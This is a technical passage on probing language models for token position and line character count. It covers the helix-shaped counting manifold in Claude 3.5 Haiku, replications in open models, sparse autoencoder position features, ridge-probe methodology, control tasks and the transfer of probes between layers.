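Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this situation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. To do this well, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Unlike the position index t, this count is in characters and restarts at every line break.

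Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which happens to be the same score as in the half-circle example. The researchers point out that this score does not show that the model represents the count along a single line.

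Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed that six directions captured 95% of the variance. In these six dimensions, the mean vectors form a twisting curve that looks like a helix when plotted along the first three. They call such a curve a manifold. It is one-dimensional because the count alone determines where a token lies on it, but the curve needs about six dimensions to contain it.

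Attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, several heads attend to the previous line break for a number of tokens, then spread their attention over more recent ones. The line break is their reference point, much as the start token is for the position index. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the heads make this shift at different distances from the line break, so their sum is curved. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

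#### Why a curve separates neighbouring counts better

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would use a curve. One is that a curve can keep the vectors for nearby counts far apart without making them very long. The model needs this separation to distinguish nearby counts despite noise when it decides whether a word fits. On a straight line, moving all neighbours further apart requires a longer line, and very long vectors cause problems elsewhere in a transformer. Normalisation also rescales each vector before a layer uses it, which removes much of the benefit of length.

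When vector length is limited, a curve can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line can. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1. If 150 counts are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.013 apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart, about three times as far. With six dimensions, a model can combine three circles that go round once, twice and three times over the 150 counts. If it shrinks the circles so that every vector still has length 1, neighbours are 0.09 apart, nearly seven times as far as on the line.

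Fitting the counts into a few dimensions makes some distant counts more similar than they would otherwise be. Gurnee and colleagues see this in Haiku, where the similarity between two counts falls as the counts move apart, becomes negative and then rises again. They call this pattern ringing, and show that it also appears when one compresses an ideal set of vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions.

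The other reason is that a model can compare two quantities more easily if it represents them on curves. Attention compares vectors through dot products. If the count and the line width were each represented as a length along the same direction, their dot product would be the count times the width, which does not measure how much room is left. For example, the product is 2,000 at count 40 in a line of width 50, and 15,000 at count 100 in a line of width 150.

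The dot product of two unit vectors on a circle is the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on the difference between the two quantities. A head can rotate one circle relative to the other so that the product is largest when, say, five characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. One such head responds similarly to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different rotations together distinguish the two. The resulting estimate of the characters remaining also lies on a curve, mostly in two dimensions. Haiku can compute this quantity because it can infer the line width from earlier lines, but nothing in a text fixes the number of tokens still to come.

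#### What the interventions showed

The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the leading directions of the mean vectors from the residual stream in one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random directions.

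They also changed the model's internal character count on a single prompt. The prompt's last line contained 42 characters out of a maximum of 50, and the next word needed ten, so the correct continuation was a line break. In three early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count at the last two tokens and added the mean vector for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

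Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in a common format for code changes. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the prompt, which drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

Together, these results are good evidence that Haiku uses the six-dimensional representation. They don't show that it uses the direction the linear probe found, because the interventions changed whole subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues list one-dimensional regression probes among their early mistakes. When they started with probes, they didn't know which quantities the model represents, at which tokens, or in what shape.

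### The same test in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the probing part of the study on open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted a linear probe for the character count at each layer, and computed how much of the mean vectors' variance lies in three directions. They also measured how often the models predict a line break where one belongs.

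| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three directions | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% (all Gemma 3 sizes) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% (all GPT-2 sizes) |

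The replication partly succeeded. The stronger models have smooth, low-dimensional curves, often with a clear helix in the first three dimensions. But no probe came close to an R² of 0.985, and the best layer was never among the first two. If counts are spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters. Some of the gap could come from the data, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and R² depends on how widely the true counts vary.

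The probe score also predicts behaviour poorly. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a low score, although the Gemma 3 models do well at the task. Its curve may bend back on itself, as in the full-circle example, but noise could also lower the score. Fitting the count to the mean vectors along their leading directions would help distinguish these explanations, because averaging removes most of the noise.

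GPT-2's position part is very large in Song and Zhong's measurements, but the number of characters since the last line break is hard to read from it. A strong signal for the number of tokens since the start of the text does not give a probe that character count.

Sinii and Balagansky describe their probing as correlational and did not repeat the interventions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened in an open model by training it. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B and trained them only to move the model's internal representations of character count towards an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct line breaks.

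Training on the curve can improve the behaviour, but a cleaner curve isn't enough to explain the improvement. Todd and colleagues report that inserting the ideal geometry into the original model does not produce the same gain. In a parallel experiment on adding months, copying the improved representations into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, whereas the trained model reached 73.3%. The training must also have changed something outside the directions it targeted.

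### Position features in sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a quantity the experimenter has chosen, while sparse autoencoders let researchers look for position without choosing it first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent or feature, has a direction and a nonnegative strength. Researchers then examine which tokens activate each latent.

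Some latents behave as though position lay along a line. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the two most frequently active latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small always tracked position. One grew stronger later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other grew stronger towards the start and was active on about 35%. The third most frequently active latent responded most strongly to the first token.

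Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found more kinds of position latents in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the distance from the start of the text, others the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. Paragraph and sentence latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents for the start of the text occur throughout the model. Frequently active latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The autoencoder needs two latents to describe one line, one for each side of zero, because a latent's activation can't be negative.

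Sun and colleagues identified position latents by rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. They required a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4. This finds latents that rise or fall steadily, but it would miss a latent that is active only in the middle of a text, because the rise and the fall cancel out.

Researchers who look for any change with position find many latents that each peak at a particular position. Sinii and Balagansky ranked latents by how much their average strength varied with the character count. One of the top latents peaks near character 62 in Llama-3.1-8B, and one peaks near 69 in Gemma-2-9B. The peaks of the top 20 latents cover almost the whole line. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method to find ten such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. About two are active at most counts, and the features for higher counts cover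 wider ranges. Combining the ten features closely reproduces the curve of mean vectors, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

A single feature of this kind would be a poor one-dimensional probe because its strength is zero over most of the line and, where it is active, takes each value twice, once while rising and once while falling. A regression probe can still score well by giving small weights to the early features and large weights to the late ones. The probe's direction w is then a weighted combination of many features and need not match any direction in the autoencoder's dictionary.

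## Choosing the target, fitting the probe and scoring it

### Choosing the target

If all texts have the same length T, the three targets are equivalent. If w·h + b is the best linear probe for the position index t, then −w·h + (T − b) is the best probe for the remaining count, and (w·h + b)/T is the best probe for the progress fraction. All three probes use the same direction, up to sign, and have the same R², and their MAEs differ only in units.

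When texts differ in length, a token's index does not determine the fraction of the text completed or the number of tokens remaining. In a collection with equally many texts of 100 and 1,000 tokens, token 90 is 90% of the way through a short text and 9% of the way through a long one. A predictor given only the index minimizes squared error at this token by predicting the average, 49.5%, which is always off by 40.5 percentage points. The number of tokens remaining is either 10 or 910, and the best prediction is 460.

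Such a predictor can still score well overall. After token 100 only the long texts continue, so the index gives the exact progress fraction, and these tokens make up 900 of every 1,100. The table shows the R² of three predictors of the progress fraction, each fitted on all tokens without using activations.

| Predictor | R², all tokens | R², first 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0 | −0.53 |
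| Best straight line in t | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| Average progress at each t | 0.85 | 0.27 |

A probe with an R² of 0.80 on this collection would beat the straight line but do worse than a table of averages indexed by token count. To test whether a model represents more than the token count, the experimenter needs texts of varied length and a separate score for the positions that short and long texts share.

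The baseline also depends on how the experimenter samples tokens. If every text contributes the same number of tokens, token 90 comes from a short text ten times as often as from a long one, and the best estimate of progress at that token rises from 49.5% to about 83%. The baseline and the probe should therefore use the same sample.

### Collecting and splitting the activations

The experimenter runs the frozen model over each text and stores h_t at the chosen layer with its label. For a response the model wrote itself, one pass over the finished text is enough, because the causal mask makes the residual streams the same as during generation. Merzouk and colleagues concatenated the streams of all layers into one input for their main probe. That probe still outputs a single number, but it reads all layers rather than one direction at one layer.

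The training and test sets must contain different texts, not just different tokens. In Song and Zhong's decomposition, all tokens of a text share a context part, which can help identify that text. With 500 texts and 4,096 coordinates, some weight vector will usually map every text's context part exactly to that text's length. If tokens from the same text are in both sets, the probe can use the lengths it fitted in training to score very well on the remaining count, but it would fail on new texts.

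Neighbouring tokens cause a similar problem for the position index. Their residual streams are often alike and their labels differ by one, so a probe can easily place a test token that sits between two training tokens. For this purpose, a million tokens from 500 texts are closer to 500 examples than to a million. Keeping all responses to the same prompt on one side of the train/test split is also safer.

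For their list-position probe, Enouen and Galhotra drew new training and test prompts eight times, refitted the probe each time and reported the standard deviation of the accuracy, which measures how much the result depends on the particular prompts. Resampling individual tokens from one test set would make the result look more certain than it is.

### What to do with the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The working definition in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) requires the largest value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median.

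The position of the first token, rather than the word itself, causes its spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that, across seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary items they tested produced a spike at the start of a sequence but rarely did so later in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, which pushes its stream towards the direction that triggers the spike. In Llama 2 7B, the spikes enter the stream in the second layer and disappear in the 31st of 32 layers, so they affect a probe on a middle layer but not one at the input.

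The size varies with the model's design. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a value of 17,536 at the first token in layer 8 of Pythia-410M. In a version with an extra gate on the attention output, no value exceeded 378.

These values can damage a fit even though they affect few tokens. Suppose one coordinate varies by about 1 among ordinary tokens but equals 1,000 at the first token of every 1,000-token text. Its standard deviation over all tokens is then about 32. After the usual rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary tokens vary by only about 0.03, and the probe would need a weight about 32 times as large to use any position signal in that coordinate.

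In short texts, the spike can instead inflate the score. A detector that recognises only the first token gets an R² of 0.27 for the position index on 10-token texts, but 0.003 on 1,000-token texts.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, as Song and Zhong did, from the fit and from all baselines. This may not be enough, since *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the spikes occur at the start or at delimiters, depending on the model. Plotting the largest absolute value at each token shows where the spikes are.

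### Standardising and fitting

The coordinates of the residual stream differ in scale, so the experimenter subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The experimenter must compute both values from the training texts alone and use the same values on the test texts.

Let X be the matrix of standardised activations, with one row for each of n training tokens and one column for each of d coordinates. Let y be the list of targets minus their mean. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

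Σ(y − Xw)² + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, and b is the mean of the training targets. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. To use the probe on raw activations, one divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusts b. The matrix XᵀX has only d rows and columns, so a program can add it up text by text without keeping all the activations in memory.

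The ridge penalty matters because many coordinates of the residual stream are correlated, so the training data hardly vary along some directions. Least squares may fit noise by putting large weights on those directions. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along each principal direction by nv/(nv + λ), where n is the number of training examples and v is the variance along that direction. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 9%.

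The experimenter tries several penalties and keeps the one with the lowest error on texts that are in neither the training set nor the test set. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which predicts properties such as the place and time of entities, tries twenty values from 0.01 to 1,000 and extends the range to 100,000 for transformer activations. It chooses among them with an efficient form of leave-one-out validation, which predicts each training example from all the others. On tokens from running text, this method would favour too small a penalty, because the neighbours of each left-out token stay in the training data. Leaving out whole texts avoids the problem.

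Keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most may discard a position signal, because that signal can be small compared with the rest of the stream. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tried this with a probe for bracket nesting depth. With the ten leading directions, R² was 0.08 on sequences like those in training, lower than with the full stream.

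### One output or several

In a ten-bin probe, such as the one Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fit for progress, a softmax turns ten weighted sums into probabilities. Adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors changes every sum by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. They therefore depend only on the differences between the weight vectors, which span at most nine independent directions.

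This makes the ten-bin probe much more flexible than a scalar probe. On a full circle, the best scalar probe has an R² of 0.61, while the ten-bin probe can classify every position correctly by giving each bin a weight vector that points to the middle of its arc. Bin accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, so when the correct bin is 4, choosing bin 5 counts the same as choosing bin 10.

A probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, is even more flexible. Two such units can compute the absolute value of a coordinate x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In Chi and colleagues' untrained model, a linear probe on the attention outputs fails because only the spread of those outputs depends on position. A ReLU probe can average the absolute values of many coordinates and convert the result to a position, but no layer of the model did that computation.

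### What to compare the score with

The weakest baseline for a probe to beat is a constant prediction. The best constant is the mean of the targets for R² and the median for MAE. Merzouk and colleagues use the median.

Correlation is most useful when reported with R². If the squared correlation on new texts is well above R², the direction still puts tokens roughly in order, but the slope or the constant b no longer fits.

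For the remaining count and the progress fraction, the probe should also beat the position-only baseline. As the mixed-length example showed, this baseline should be the average target at each token count in the training texts rather than a straight line. For the position index, the baseline is perfect by definition, so an untrained copy of the model is the better comparison. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), which probes small arithmetic transformers for intermediate results, repeats its fitting procedure on the same architectures with their initial weights.

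#### Control tasks

A good score may also reflect the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

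| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo's vectors. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

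The natural counterpart for a position probe replaces each position index with a random number that is the same in every text. If the position mean vectors vary in ten directions over 1,000 positions, a linear probe can explain only about 1% of the variance of these random numbers. If they vary in as many directions as there are positions, the probe can fit the random numbers as well as the true indices. A high score for t would then show that positions are distinguishable, but not that they are in any order.

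*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags create an unnatural task, which a probe that only memorises would solve best. Scrambled positions have a similar weakness as a control. Position vectors in trained models usually change smoothly, so almost any linear probe will fail on scrambled positions, and a large gap between the real and control scores is easy to obtain.

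A more demanding control shuffles labels only among tokens at the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting how early the state is. Shuffling within positions preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the layers studied, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

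The same control works for the progress fraction. In the collection of short and long texts, shuffling the labels at token 90 assigns 90% and 9% to texts regardless of their length, so the control probe can do no better than predict the average, 49.5%. Any advantage the real probe has over the control must come from information about the individual text.

A plain shuffle of all labels is a weaker test because it leaves almost nothing to learn. Merzouk and colleagues shuffled remaining token counts across responses and, separately, within each response. Probes trained on these labels had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 from always predicting a constant. The probe trained on unshuffled labels had an error of 34.5. A probe that did well after such a shuffle would probably be benefiting from a leak between training and test data. A probe can pass this test and still be tracking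 changes in wording or a slow drift in the activations.

### The best direction for reading

It is tempting to take the fitted weights w as the place where the model stores position. A small example shows why this can go wrong. Let u be the position, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose the stream has two coordinates:

x₁ = u + noise

x₂ = the same noise

The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance is 0.09. The variance of u is 1/12, or about 0.083. A probe that uses x₁ alone has an R² of 0.083/(0.083 + 0.09), or about 0.48. The probe x₁ − x₂ recovers u exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, although x₂ contains no position information and only serves to cancel the noise.

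The example follows Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who discuss researchers reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no signal twice the weight of the channel that contains the signal.

They also give a remedy, which is to compute an activation pattern from the weights. For a probe with a single output ŷ, the pattern is

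a = Cov(h, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The pattern a has one entry per coordinate, giving the change in that coordinate when the prediction rises by 1. In the example, x₁ has a covariance of 0.083 with x₁ − x₂, and x₂ has a covariance of 0 with it, so a = (1, 0) and the signal is correctly located in x₁ alone.

Haufe and colleagues show that, for a least-squares probe, the covariance of the activations with the target has the same direction as their covariance with the prediction. The pattern for the position index is therefore proportional to Cov(h, t), which can be computed without fitting a probe. With texts of equal length, it is the slope of the best straight line through the mean activation vectors at each position.

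Predicting position on new texts requires w. Patterns are better for finding which coordinates vary with position, or whether two layers represent it in the same place, because w also changes when only the noise changes. Like a probe's score, the pattern only summarises correlations.

### Separating word number from token index

Sometimes the target is a position other than the token index, such as a word's place in its sentence. This position usually rises with the token index, so a probe can score well by reading the token index instead. Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* (2023) describes a quick experiment on GPT-2 Small that separates the two.

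Each prompt began with the same 19 or so tokens, partly because early positions often behave oddly. Seven random English words followed, and each was equally likely to be one, two or three tokens long. Nanda took the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and fitted a seven-class logistic regression probe with a softmax output to predict the word's place among the seven. He used 80% of his word list for the training prompts and the other 20% for the test prompts, so the probe could not rely on words from training.

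Because the words vary in length, the same token index can correspond to different word numbers. The fourth token after the opening may end the second word (as in 1 + 3 tokens), the third (1 + 1 + 2) or the fourth (1 + 1 + 1 + 1). When a word ends there, it is the second in 73% of cases, the third in 24% and the fourth in 3%. A probe that only counted tokens would give the same answer in all three cases.

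Nanda therefore compared the probe's predictions at fixed token indices. The predictions leaned strongly towards the correct word number, most clearly for early words. The probe did much worse on later words, though still better than chance. He did not record the overall accuracy, which would have been hard to interpret anyway. In this design, picking the most likely word number from the token index alone would be correct about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

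Nanda points out that the comparison at a fixed index still leaves one easy cue. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the first token of each of these words begins with a space, so a word whose last token also begins with a space is only one token long. At a given token index, shorter words mean a higher word number, and a probe could use this without any count of words. Nanda suggests balancing the data so that, for example, third and fourth words are equally common at token 25. This would remove the token index as a cue, but the experimenter would also have to match the length of the last word.

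In *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, a student project at Northwestern University, Baldwin and Newkirk repeated the experiment with ten random words. Their ten-class probe was right about 75% of the time, and accuracy peaked in layers 3 and 4. They acknowledge that word number and token index are clearly correlated in their data. They drew the words from a list of the 10,000 most common. Many of these are probably single tokens in GPT-2, so token counting may explain more of their result than of Nanda's.

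Baldwin and Newkirk then used ordinary sentences, grouping word numbers into equally common bins. With ten bins, the probe on GPT-2 Small was right 63% of the time on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, and 45% on presidential speeches. A probe on a randomly initialised model scored about 10%, which is chance level. The trained model therefore has something the random one lacks, but that could still be a count of tokens since the last full stop. They did not compare the probe with a predictor given that count. They also suggest replacing the bins with a regression, which would test whether word number lies in order along one direction.

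## Comparing layers and moving a probe between them

Every layer changes the residual stream, so a probe's score applies only to the layer where it was fitted. Fitting a new probe at each layer shows where in the model position is readable. To test whether the model keeps position along the same direction, an experimenter can apply one layer's probe unchanged at another layer. For example, position may be easy to read at layers 5 and 20 but along unrelated directions, in which case the probe from layer 5 would fail at layer 20.

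### Fitting a new probe at each layer

Haviv and colleagues made an early comparison of layers in their four 24-layer models, which used learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, ALiBi and no positional encoding, respectively. They trained a separate two-layer nonlinear probe on the output of each layer and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. With 1,024 positions, always predicting the middle would give an average error of about 256 tokens.

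In the model without an encoding, the error started at the level of random guessing, because the input holds only token embeddings. Position became readable within four layers. By the middle of the model, the probe did about as well as on the model with learned vectors. The error rose again in the last layers of all four models.

The model without an encoding also appeared to hold more position information than the ALiBi model, although the ALiBi model predicted the next token best of the four. A model that receives the distances between tokens in every layer may have little need for an absolute count, so the amount of position information a probe can read does not measure how well a model handles order.

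To test their explanation that position information comes from the causal mask, Haviv and colleagues trained models without the mask to fill in hidden words. Perplexity was about 4 with any of the three position encodings and 147 with none. They also shuffled the earlier tokens in the input of a left-to-right model without a position encoding. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token, rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the position information it acquires, but the test doesn't seem to establish this. Shuffling also breaks up phrases, so the loss would also rise for a model that tracked only which words are neighbours.

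#### Profiles from linear probes

Those probes were nonlinear. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* reports layer-by-layer results for linear probes, fitted by ridge regression on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested on 100 others. The models are small six-layer encoders. One of them adds a learned number, called a relative bias, to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens. The table shows R² for a token's position in the document and for its progress through its sentence.

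| Target | Encoding | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document position | Learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Document position | Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Document position | RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Sentence progress | Learned vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
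| Sentence progress | Relative bias | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sentence progress | RoPE | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

(For the 0.24 in the first row, the paper's text gives 0.34.) The late loss appears here too and is steepest where position was most readable. Sentence progress, by contrast, is hard to read from the first layer's output, even with learned vectors, and the RoPE model does nearly as well on it as the others. In a fourth model, which keeps position and content in separate coordinates, only the content coordinates predicted sentence progress. The layers apparently compute it from words and punctuation, including those at the end of the sentence, which an encoder can access.

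The best layer for one target may be a poor choice for another. Merzouk and colleagues found that the probe's error in predicting the remaining count falls through the middle layers and stays level in the upper third of the model.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) reports how accurately a linear readout recovers a token's position at each layer of a 22-layer decoder that processes images and text. The researchers ran 40 synthetic screenshots through the model, each as 729 image tokens. Accuracy rose from 0.554 at the input to 0.942 at layer 12, then fell slightly to 0.880 at the end. Every fourth layer had no RoPE. To see whether those layers behave differently, the researchers compared each layer's accuracy with the average of its two neighbours, which cancels any steady trend with depth. Layers with a causal mask can add position information without RoPE, as the models without any positional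 encoding show, although the researchers state that a layer without RoPE can only pass on or mix such information.

Ruscio and colleagues compared layers in RoPE models that generate text, using attention scores, not probes. They estimated what share of the absolute-position effect comes from the residual stream rather than the mask. The share stayed between 0.15 and 0.30 across the layers of Qwen-2.5-3B and between 0.50 and 0.70 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Mistral-7B it grew from about 0.50 to almost 0.90. They attribute this growth to Mistral's sliding windows, but their texts had 256 tokens and the original Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096, so the window can't have excluded any tokens. A growing share also doesn't mean position becomes easier to read, because the total effect may shrink.

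#### Why the last layers may lose position

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score for every item in its vocabulary. In Haviv and colleagues' models, the stream has 2,048 coordinates and the vocabulary about 50,000 items, so almost any direction in the stream affects some of the scores. A position signal left there would raise some scores and lower others as the text grew longer. The token count is little help in predicting the next word, so training should favour removing the signal.

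Song and Zhong's measurements on GPT-2 fit this account. On web text, the relative norm of the position part is still 0.97 after layer 8. Over the last four layers it falls to 0.84, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.08. On computer code it falls earlier, to 0.81 at layer 4 and 0.49 at layer 8, so a profile measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

The encoder study tested the explanation directly. In its model with separate coordinates, the output matrix uses only the content coordinates. The researchers also trained a second version whose output matrix uses all the coordinates. Probes on the two versions scored about the same up to the second-to-last layer, but in the last layer R² dropped markedly only in the second version. This is good evidence that the pressure to predict words causes at least part of the drop, though only for small encoders that fill in hidden words.

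### What a later layer does to an old probe

Suppose an experimenter fits a probe with weights w and constant b at layer ℓ and applies it at a later layer m. Let a be the sum of everything that the layers in between add to the stream. Then

h^(m) = h^(ℓ) + a

w·h^(m) + b = (w·h^(ℓ) + b) + w·a

The probe's new output equals its old prediction plus w·a. Whether the probe still works depends on how w·a varies from token to token. The table assumes that the probe was perfect at layer ℓ for positions 1 to 1,000. "Refitting" means choosing a new scale and offset for the probe's output while keeping the direction w.

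| w·a | Output at layer m | R² | Correlation | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at every token | t + 300 | −0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 2t | −3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,001 − 2t | 1,001 − t | −3.0 | −1 | 1 |
| −t | 0 | −3.0 | undefined | 0 |
| Noise, standard deviation 289 | t + noise | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If later layers add a constant along w, every prediction shifts by the same amount. This can push R² below zero, but refitting corrects it. Refitting also corrects an addition proportional to t, which rescales the predictions or reverses them. It can't help if later layers have subtracted the signal along w, and it helps only partly if they have added variation unrelated to position.

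Plotting w·a against t distinguishes these cases. A slope near −1 means that later layers erased the signal along w, while a slope near 0 with a wide scatter means that they obscured it with unrelated variation.

#### How far GPT-2's stream moves

Song and Zhong fed GPT-2 sequences of 512 random tokens and measured the length of the residual stream vectors after each layer. It was 10.92 times the input length after the first layer and 109.8 times after the last. The layers also changed the vectors' direction, since the cosine similarity between the input and every later layer was close to 0, and stretching alone would have left it at 1. If the layers had only stretched the vectors, the old probe's output would have grown by the same factor, apart from the constant b, and refitting would have corrected it.

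The first layer's input could survive in full even if the cosine between the vectors before and after the layer is close to 0. If the layer adds a vector at right angles to its input, and the sum is 10.92 times as long as the input, the cosine between the input and the sum is 1/10.92, or about 0.09. After the last layer, the cosine would be about 0.01.

Even so, a probe fitted at the input would probably have trouble at later layers. If the addition pointed in a random direction for each token, its component along w would typically be about 0.4 times the input vector's length (10.9/√768). By the last layer, the component would be about 4 times the input vector's length, far more than any position signal the input could hold. Real additions are not random, and in GPT-2 they carry a good deal of position information, so they may rescale the probe's output as well as add noise to it. Measurement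 is needed to determine which effect is larger.

#### What residual connections don't guarantee

The old stream remains as a term in the sum, but this does not imply that probes will transfer between layers. Hewitt warns against this kind of inference in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Each layer computes its addition from the stream through normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward part, so nothing in the architecture keeps w·a small, constant or proportional to t. Being a sum also guarantees very little, because one can write any layer of a network without residual connections as a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

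Hewitt also rejects the description of layers as reading the stream linearly, because a function that begins with a matrix multiplication need not be linear as a whole. A layer's first step can still pick out a single direction, but Hewitt's objection undermines any prediction about what the layer then adds.

Hewitt's example of a method that people justify this way is the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the stream at middle layers, in effect moving a probe from the last layer to earlier ones. He grants that such methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that tolerate additive changes. He advises judging each method by its results.

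### The matrix of fitting and test layers

The direct test is to try every probe at every layer.

1. Use the same texts and tokens at all layers, with separate texts for training and testing. Leave out the first token, since its spikes appear and disappear between layers.
2. Fit a probe at each layer, choosing the ridge penalty separately for each.
3. Convert each probe to weights on the raw activations. Standardising with the new layer's means and standard deviations would change the direction under test.
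4. Apply each probe to the test texts at every layer and record R².
5. On the training texts, refit the scale and offset of each probe's output at each layer, and record R² on the test texts again.

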